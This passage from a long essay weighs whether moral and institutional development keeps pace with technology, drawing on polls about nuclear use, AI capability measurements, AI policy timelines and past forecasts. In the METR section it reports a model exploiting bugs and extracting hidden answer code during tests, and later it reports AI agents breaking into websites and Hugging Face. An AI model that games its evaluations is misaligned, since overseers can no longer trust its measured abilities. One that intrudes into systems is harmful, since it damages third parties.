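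When the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 56 per cent preferred to drop it, compared with 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million. With roughly 200 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. About 60 per cent of each group said they would approve if the president went ahead. Another group considered an attack with ordinary bombs that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 per cent preferred it to the ground war.

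The answers suggest some reluctance to use nuclear weapons in particular, since more people chose ordinary bombs when the death toll was the same. But they give little sign of a taboo strong enough to restrain a president. As in the bird survey, multiplying the deaths by twenty had at most a small effect on the answers.

The scenario was designed to make the bomb attractive, with a clear choice and a known number of American lives at stake. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) reran a version of it and found less support for the strike when they first asked people to consider whether it would be ethical or legal. As with extinction, a brief prompt changed the result. In a real war, some people would raise such questions while others called for revenge.

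Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and in each country people became more willing to support a nuclear strike when they read that it would work better than a conventional one. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco (2023) described a war with NATO over the Baltic states to a sample of Russians and found most of them averse to nuclear use. Russians may be more cautious, the scenario may have made nuclear use less tempting, or respondents may have been reluctant to give a pollster their real views.

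### Whether people are becoming better

Most people think morals are getting worse, and have thought so for as long as pollsters have asked. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, in *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), collected 177 questions that pollsters put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. People in dozens of other countries answered similarly.

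Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys in which people described the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before. About 4.5 million people answered such questions between 1965 and 2020, and their answers hardly changed. If each generation had been worse than the last, these reports should have worsened. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people perceive a decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers and forget the unpleasant parts of the past more readily than the pleasant ones.

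This is strong evidence against relying on anyone's impression that morals are collapsing, including a philosopher's, but weaker evidence that morals have stayed the same. Sauer notes that moral standards can rise faster than behaviour improves. Someone today might call a remark disrespectful that their grandfather would not have noticed, so ratings could stay steady even if behaviour had improved. The ratings also concern conduct such as politeness to neighbours, which has little to do with refusing to bomb a city.

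Answers to questions about particular attitudes have changed much more. Gallup found that approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 per cent of Americans in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2022) analysed 7.1 million online tests of how quickly Americans associate groups with good or bad words, a measure that is harder to fake than a stated opinion. Between 2007 and 2020, bias against gay people fell by about 65 per cent and racial bias by about a quarter, while bias against old, disabled and fat people barely changed. The volunteers who take such tests aren't typical Americans, but the contrast between groups suggests that people become fairer to those whose treatment has become a public issue, rather than fairer in general.

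Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) found that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and personal freedom, as rich Western countries changed faster than most others. They used the World Values Survey, which covered about 400,000 people in 76 countries over that period. This divergence counts against the expectation that moral development will make agreements between governments easier, because two countries can each become more humane by their own standards and still trust each other less.

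Psychologists have only recently begun to measure the moral circle. Daniel Crimston and colleagues (2016) gave people a list of 30 entities, from relatives and foreigners to chickens and trees, and asked how much moral concern each deserved. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 90, and people with higher scores said they would make greater sacrifices for others. The scale is only a decade old, so it can't show a long-run trend. It also records only what people say and, as animal farming shows, people can place chickens inside their moral circle and still eat them.

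### What people do under pressure

People can answer a questionnaire without having to act on their answers, so researchers have compared what people say with what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90 per cent of those who replied said no. The businesses treated the couple better than these replies suggested, perhaps because it is harder to turn away a polite couple in person than by letter.

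People sometimes accept in practice what they reject in theory. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) asked students whether they would press a button to give one mouse an electric shock if this spared five others, and 66 per cent said yes. When another group faced a real cage and what they believed was a real shock, 84 per cent pressed the button. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did little to predict what they did in front of the mice.

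Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and their later repeat come closest to measuring behaviour under pressure at two distant dates. In the early 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give increasingly strong shocks to a man in the next room, who was an actor. In one version, 33 of 40 people carried on after 150 volts, when the man first demanded to be let out. Jerry Burger repeated the procedure in 2006 but stopped it at that point for ethical reasons, when 28 of 40 people were ready to continue. The fall from 82.5 to 70 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

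Americans changed their minds about race, sex and authority between those dates, yet most participants still obeyed an experimenter who told them to hurt a stranger. Two groups of 40 are weak evidence for a claim about half a century, and Burger screened out people who might find the experience too stressful. A larger body of evidence is more encouraging. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American experiments from 1956 to 2017 in which strangers could cooperate or cheat for money, and found that cooperation had risen slightly. But the players risked only a few dollars and faced no physical danger.

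Only a few leaders can decide to use nuclear weapons, and no survey of the public can show how they would act. Leaders have secret intelligence, advisers and a sense of their place in history, and they may have only minutes to choose. Reid Pauly (2018) came closer to evidence about them by studying the records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They seem to have been more careful than the public in the Iran survey, although they knew that their choices would have no real consequences.

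The people who reach high office are not a random sample of the public. Ambition and willingness to take risks may help them get there, and so may patience and good judgement. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A survey of the leaders of every nuclear-armed country would yield at most nine replies, and even leaders who answered honestly might not know what they would do.

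## Artificial intelligence: growth in capability and the response of institutions

Some philosophers expect artificial intelligence to force governments to make a great many decisions in a hurry, as a nuclear alert forces a leader to make one. AI is also a useful test of the gap argument because researchers now measure its abilities every few months, and the dates of the laws responding to it are known.

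### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do was growing about 25-fold a year. By comparison, the number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent a year.

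That figure combines three trends. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. Together these gave a yearly gain of more than tenfold, which developers could use to run about ten times as many copies of an equally able model on the same hardware. The hardware for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying this by ten gives 25.

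While AI does only a small share of research, this growth adds little to total research effort. But if AI one day contributed as much as all human researchers together, a year later it would contribute 25 times as much as they do, and total research effort would have grown thirteenfold instead of by a few per cent. Progress would speed up by less than that, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, but it could still speed up a great deal.

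MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on electricity and other inputs to stop the growth of training runs after roughly another 10,000-fold increase, probably within a decade. Progress could continue beyond that if AI systems improved their own software. They see a roughly even chance that this progress would keep accelerating, which requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. Otherwise, the first improvements would lead to smaller ones until the process stopped.

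All of this extrapolates from a few years of rough data. For 2022 to 2024, the plausible range for annual growth in training computation was 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The forecast also depends on AI becoming able to do what researchers do, and counting copies can't show that it will.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's next point matters more for the gap argument: people would still think, learn and negotiate at their old speed while technology sped up. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. They compare the mismatch to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to calm his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that being forced to decide within 24 hours would have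 been much riskier.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster growth can be fatal when technology accelerates and safety policy does not speed up with it. If technology advanced ten times faster but diplomacy did not, the 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol would bring 130 years' worth of inventions.

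MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments that would force important and hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Governments might face new biological weapons and swarms of drones while a small group used AI to seize power. They might also have to decide whether digital minds have rights and who owns resources in space. Advanced AI could help with some of these challenges, but some decisions would come before it was capable enough. Other decisions are easier to make early. For example, countries are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it.

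This argument assumes only that human deliberation can't speed up much, which is easier to defend than most claims about moral progress. It can hold even if morals are improving.

### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people an hour, however long the model takes.

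Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from about 7.6 months to 3.6.

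The estimates have become very uncertain, however. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, which was too short to measure the strongest models well. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement is becoming harder.

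Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs with cheating.

Other critics doubt that the test measures the right thing. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that its tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. METR's own researchers acknowledge some of these limits: computers score the original tasks automatically, few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore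 train models by rewarding correct answers.

A deeper problem is that capability has no proper unit. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark can be a tiny improvement or an enormous one. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. The horizon is measured in hours, but a model with a 16-hour horizon may not be able to do twice as much good or harm as one with an 8-hour horizon. METR's data are good evidence that models are improving quickly at software work, but much weaker evidence about technological capacity, which includes what someone could do with a model in a laboratory or a war.

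### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

There is now some evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's feedback loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it.

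The result depends on how METR analysed the scores. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts by saying that the details would help others go faster too (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

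In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported working about 12 times as productively with the newest internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and the contrast with the figure of 1.9 suggests why. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to decide which experiments to run and wait for them to finish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, performed in ordinary research work. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running finished models.

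These figures fall well short of METR's horizons. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's tests greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that this overestimate is growing. He seems right that they overestimate current ability, since models with a horizon of many hours on tidy tasks still fail at least half of the much shorter tasks at OpenAI. But a success rate that doubles in seven months is rising quickly, and it may understate progress because people may give better agents harder work.

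OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. That is only about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024 (iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)). OpenAI's researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models.

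An earlier experiment by METR found even less. It was based on a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from an already highly optimised version. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two improved it by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. AI was cheaper on small budgets, but people did better as budgets grew.

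Together these findings suggest that AI is helping people build AI, probably by a useful amount, but they don't show that this help will become self-reinforcing. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with either of MacAskill and Moorhouse's possibilities. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

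### The pace of policy

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, presents the gap argument to a wide audience. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei thinks people are about to receive enormous power and finds it "deeply unclear" whether their political and social systems are mature enough for it. He writes that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable and says the odds are good if people act carefully.

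In a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving governments to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree, and estimates that early official actions are at least a year behind the technology. He explains that for several years Anthropic asked only for transparency because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules might have missed them. Now he wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with outside testers and the power to block a model that carries unacceptable risks. In medicine, however, he worries more that slow regulators will hold back good treatments, since a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through their checks.

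Readers have reason to be cautious about his claims, because he heads an AI company and benefits if investors believe that its products are about to transform the world. Strict rules may also burden smaller rivals more than his own company. But he is asking for governments to have the power to stop his company's products. The measurements from METR and OpenAI are better evidence on the pace of AI than his impressions from inside the company.

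Governments have done more than nothing. The main measures so far have the following dates.

| Date | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's law on the most advanced models takes effect | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
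| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies voluntarily promise internal controls |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Developers must disclose safety measures and promptly report incidents |
| 2028 | Illinois begins yearly audits | Independent auditors check whether developers comply |

Bills in Congress would go further, for example by requiring tests before release or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law (Tam, *United States*). The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda when the new Congress meets in January (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The Justice Department said in December that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026).

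Institutions have responded to AI quickly by historical standards. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. By comparison, 18 years passed between Hiroshima and the first test ban. But the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Starting early didn't help much with a technology that nobody had foreseen, as Popper's argument about future knowledge would suggest.

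Officials can also use existing laws. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that after AI agents broke into other people's websites, a few states have sued or are considering suing, generally under ordinary consumer protection law. Counting only new AI laws therefore makes institutions look slower than they are.

Companies have also shown some restraint. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It announced a wider pause in September, but by November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reported that staff weeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. In September Amodei called on all the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI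 supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not. According to METR's figures, his own company, Anthropic, was then developing models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Voluntary rules also leave a company to judge itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

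The European law entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models two years later. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, it doubled six times in between and grew 64-fold. The delay in months and the horizon in hours of software work measure different things, and neither measures the risk of a disaster. The 64-fold figure would be the same whether the law was strict or weak, and whether the models had become better at making weapons or only at bookkeeping.

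Passing a law doesn't prove that it protects people either. The American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and a developer can publish an honest safety plan that doesn't work. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust but Verify* that much depends on how California puts its law into practice, a year after passing it. A fairer comparison would measure how much harm people could do with each new model and how much of that harm the rules prevent. The laws and audits are too new to provide much evidence of either.

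### The case that AI is a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They accept that AI is important and that its methods may improve quickly, but they reject the idea that governments face a sudden break.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and using those products, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening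 reaction to infection, that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases.

They also think that counts of users overstate how much has changed. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Those figures are now old, but companies still hesitate to hand over control to AI. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's test won't by itself persuade them to do so.

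They think benchmarks also mislead because developers test what is easy to test. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, most of which the exam doesn't test. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

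Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people can limit what an AI system may do, monitor it and keep the ability to switch it off, as with other complicated machines. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. So they recommend making society more resilient, for example through stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease, rather than trying to restrict AI to a few trusted parties. They fear that this would concentrate power and leave everyone vulnerable if the restrictions failed.

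If they are right about the economy, the gap argument is much weaker. Legislators would have decades to respond as the technology spread, and a century of change would not happen in a decade, because people would invent things faster than anyone could use them.

But slow spread protects people less well against deliberate misuse. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and answer to a regulator, while a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers doesn't. We can therefore learn little from average adoption rates about the extreme individuals who worry Schneier. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders have the same tools and often get them first, so they can, for example, find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers find them. They can add that someone with a recipe for a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skill. Both answers are reasonable,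 but they depend on whether defenders act in time, and a hospital that takes years to adopt new software may be just as slow to install repairs.

The finding that AI speeds up AI research is also harder to reconcile with predictions of slow change. AI companies adopt new tools early, face few regulators and have strong reasons to hurry, so the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest there. Change could still be rapid inside those companies and slow everywhere else, at least until their models can do tasks that now need a whole organisation.

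### Whether AI could help people catch up

AI might also speed up the moral and institutional development that lags behind technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build tools for checking claims, advising leaders and helping rivals negotiate, so that people are already using them when decisions start to come quickly. They expect the fastest progress in subjects that people can advance by reasoning alone, and moral philosophy looks like one of these. Their list of the last century's ideas includes fascism as well as universal human rights, feminism and concern for animals, so AI could speed up political thinking without improving it.

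The early evidence is discouraging. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. METR's staff also found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for ethics. If models keep improving fastest where answers are easy to check, they will help weapons designers sooner than moral philosophers. This could change, since the tests are new and models have become good at many things they used to do badly.

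Animal farming shows that people can accept a moral claim without acting on it, so they may lack motivation rather than better arguments. A wise adviser can't supply that motivation, and an AI adviser might even weaken it if people come to treat hard choices as the machine's responsibility. Anders feared something similar from any authority imposed from above.

The prospects seem better for institutions. Inspectors could use AI to read thousands of safety reports, and negotiators could use it to find terms both sides would accept or to detect treaty breaches. Faster analysis might have revealed the damage from CFCs years earlier. But legislators still have to trust the analysis and vote, and they may not trust it if it comes from a company they are trying to regulate.

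## Earlier forecasts and how they turned out

For more than a century, writers have forecast how institutions would cope with new technology. Some based their forecasts on the gap between technological capacity and moral development, others on past trends. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check, though it is too early to judge those about AI.

### Snow's ten years

One of the most confident forecasts came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to American scientists in December 1960, he said that accepting limits on nuclear weapons, starting with an agreement to stop testing them, was a risk, but that without an agreement the arms race was certain to accelerate. In that case, he said, China and several other countries would have nuclear bombs within six years at most, and within ten at most "some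 of those bombs are going off".

Snow's reasoning fits the simple hazard model. Scientists knew that plutonium was fairly easy to make, so he expected more countries to get bombs. If enough countries made enough bombs, he reasoned, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He did not allow for a fall in the risk per bomb.

Ten years later, no nuclear bomb had gone off outside a test. In Snow's defense, his forecast applied only if there was no agreement, and three governments did agree in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. But they went on testing underground, the superpowers kept adding warheads, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964, well within the six years he had given. Much of what he expected without an agreement happened anyway, though the bombs spread to fewer countries than he thought.

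Snow's failed forecast counts against his certainty more than against his worry. Being 99 per cent sure of an explosion within ten years implies a risk of about 37 per cent a year. If the true risk was 5 per cent a year, which would still be alarming, there was a 60 per cent chance of ten years without an explosion. Four weeks after he spoke, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

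### Optimists before 1914

Before the First World War, several well-informed people made the opposite mistake. One was Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder who published a six-volume study of modern weapons in 1898. He worked out that smokeless powder and rapid-firing rifles would give defenders a huge advantage. Soldiers would dig trenches, and the war would drag on until economies and governments broke down. He concluded that war between great powers had become impossible, except as a form of suicide.

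Bloch foresaw the fighting of 1914 to 1918 better than most generals, but he wrongly expected governments to foresee it too and hold back from war.

Other forecasts were based on trade and finance. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer enrich an industrial country. He claimed only that war would be futile, and he wrote the book because he feared that governments didn't know it, but people often remember him as having said that war could not happen. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, did make that prediction. He wrote in 1913 that the great European war, always threatening, would never come, because the bankers would not find the money for it.

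Someone who ignored these arguments and counted wars instead would have done no better. Europe's great powers fought one another four times between 1815 and 1871, or about once every 14 years, and then not at all for the next 42. If such wars had kept starting at random at the old rate, the chance of so long a gap would have been about 5 per cent. An analyst in 1913 therefore had fairly good evidence that great-power war had become less likely, and may have been right. But war still broke out the next year, and new weapons made it far deadlier than the earlier four. A similar calculation for the years since 1945 gives about 2 per cent, which is only somewhat stronger evidence than the analyst had in 1913.

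Snow and Bloch both understood the technology of their day well, but they misjudged human restraint, which is harder to forecast than technology. Snow assumed that people would not become more careful as the danger grew, and Bloch assumed that they would.

### What a false alarm is worth

Steven Pinker thinks the failed predictions of doom should make people more sceptical of new warnings. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he traces such predictions from the Hebrew prophets to the fear that the Y2K bug would crash computers when the year 2000 began. He suspects people are biased when they judge forecasters, seeing those who spread fear as responsible and those who stay calm as naive. Rees (2021) reports in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that Pinker also argues that a particular kind of extreme event is unlikely to happen if it never has before.

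Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, objects that Pinker lumps prophecies based on scripture, such as a preacher's prediction of the Rapture, together with warnings based on evidence, such as a biologist's about an engineered virus. The objection is fair for the preachers, but it doesn't apply to Snow, a scientist who gave scientific reasons and was still far too sure of himself.

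Pinker and Torres also disagree about Y2K. Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses didn't prepare and had no trouble. Torres replies that programmers spent about $100 billion on repairs, and that a United States Senate report credited this work with averting a crisis, though perhaps 30 per cent of the spending was unnecessary. Comparing those who prepared with those who didn't is the right kind of test, and few warnings allow one. But the unprepared often depended less on computers, or used software that somebody else had already fixed. So the comparison suggests that people overspent, but it can't show that there was no danger.

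Torres also appeals to the observation selection effect, which is that people can only observe histories in which they survived. That can't excuse Snow's failed forecast, because millions of people would have survived a few explosions and could have confirmed them.

How much a failed forecast should count depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade at 90 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. If the decade passes without one, the evidence favours the second person by nine to one. If their estimates were instead 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent a year, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second person by only 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 243 such years to reach nine to one.

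When a confident forecaster keeps failing, people have good reason to ignore his next forecast, but his failures don't show that the world is safe. Pinker's list is therefore good evidence about how far to trust confident forecasters, and weaker evidence about how dangerous the world is.

Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, made a much more cautious prediction than Snow's. He wrote in 2003 that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would last to the end of the century, according to Yetman's *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (2026). If that risk is spread evenly over the years, civilisation had an 85 per cent chance of getting this far. Its survival so far is therefore very weak evidence about whether he was right, and weaker still if the risk grows over the century, as Rees would probably expect.

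People can also defend a failed forecast by moving its date, but this makes the forecast impossible to disprove. In 1995 Kirkpatrick Sale, a self-described neo-Luddite, predicted that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020 through simultaneous economic ruin, war between rich and poor, and environmental catastrophe. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* bet $1,000 against it, as he recalls in *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2010), and won. But a reader commenting on Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25-year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021) said that Sale was the real winner and that the collapse was "just taking a little longer than he estimated".

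### The Rees and Pinker bet

Rees also bet that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause at least a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. Bioerror meant something that has the same effect as a terrorist attack but "rises from inadvertence rather than evil intent", according to the terms quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, and the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* lists the stakes as $400, with the winnings going to charity.

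Their arguments again concern how many people have the means and how many would use them. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. This is a good answer about terrorism but a poor one about accidents, because better morals would not prevent a well-meaning researcher's mistake. Rees notes that many hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens.

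The science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks Rees deserved to win, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths from Covid-19 by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. That easily passed the threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Pinker won if the virus jumped to humans from an animal, and Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin for Covid, which would have given Pinker the money, but he and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they settled on a rule: according to Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of 11 named public health agencies declared a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. Pinker says in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they borrowed the rule from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

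Shortly before the deadline, none of the agencies had made such a statement, so Pinker was on course to win by default. By then, however, he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent, and Rees also thought a leak was more likely than not. Both men therefore believed that Pinker had probably been wrong about what happened, even though he was likely to win.

Scientists have not settled how COVID-19 originated. In *COVID's origins* (Nature, 2026), 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they do not claim certainty. Levin's *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2025) calculates odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. The figure is the product of four ratios, so an error in any of them changes it proportionally. Odds that long are hard to take at face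 value when so many specialists read the evidence the other way.

The uncertainty matters because a leak would be much stronger evidence than a natural origin. Suppose Rees had put the chance of such an event at 50 per cent and Pinker at 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented. The bet doesn't reveal their real estimates, since people can make an even bet for charity just to draw attention to a danger.) A leak would then favour Rees by ten to one, while a natural origin would favour Pinker by less than two to one, because quiet years are common even when the risk is high. If a leak did happen, it is the clearest case so far of the sudden break that believers in the gap expect, because it killed millions and no earlier accident of its kind had killed on anything like that scale. Governments may hold the evidence that would settle the question, but Rees told Ridley that he hopes nobody ever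 finds out, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between America and China.

### A tournament about extinction

Pinker has also argued that a numerical estimate of a very unlikely catastrophe only reflects how confident the forecaster feels. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to produce better estimates by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 people it recruited were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting near-term events.

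As the organisers knew, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and near-term events that indicate long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters also cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore also rewarded participants for guessing what the others would say about distant events, and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

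Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers next merged the teams. Finally, each merged team read another team's arguments and updated its forecasts. The process ran from June to October.

The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were about 9 and 20 per cent. Months of argument and cash prizes had barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they should have been able to converge on good predictions but didn't.

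The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but even the best of these was expected to close only about a twentieth of the difference. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics also saw a substantial chance of disaster. So part of the disagreement was about how soon AI would transform the world, and therefore how long people would have to prepare.

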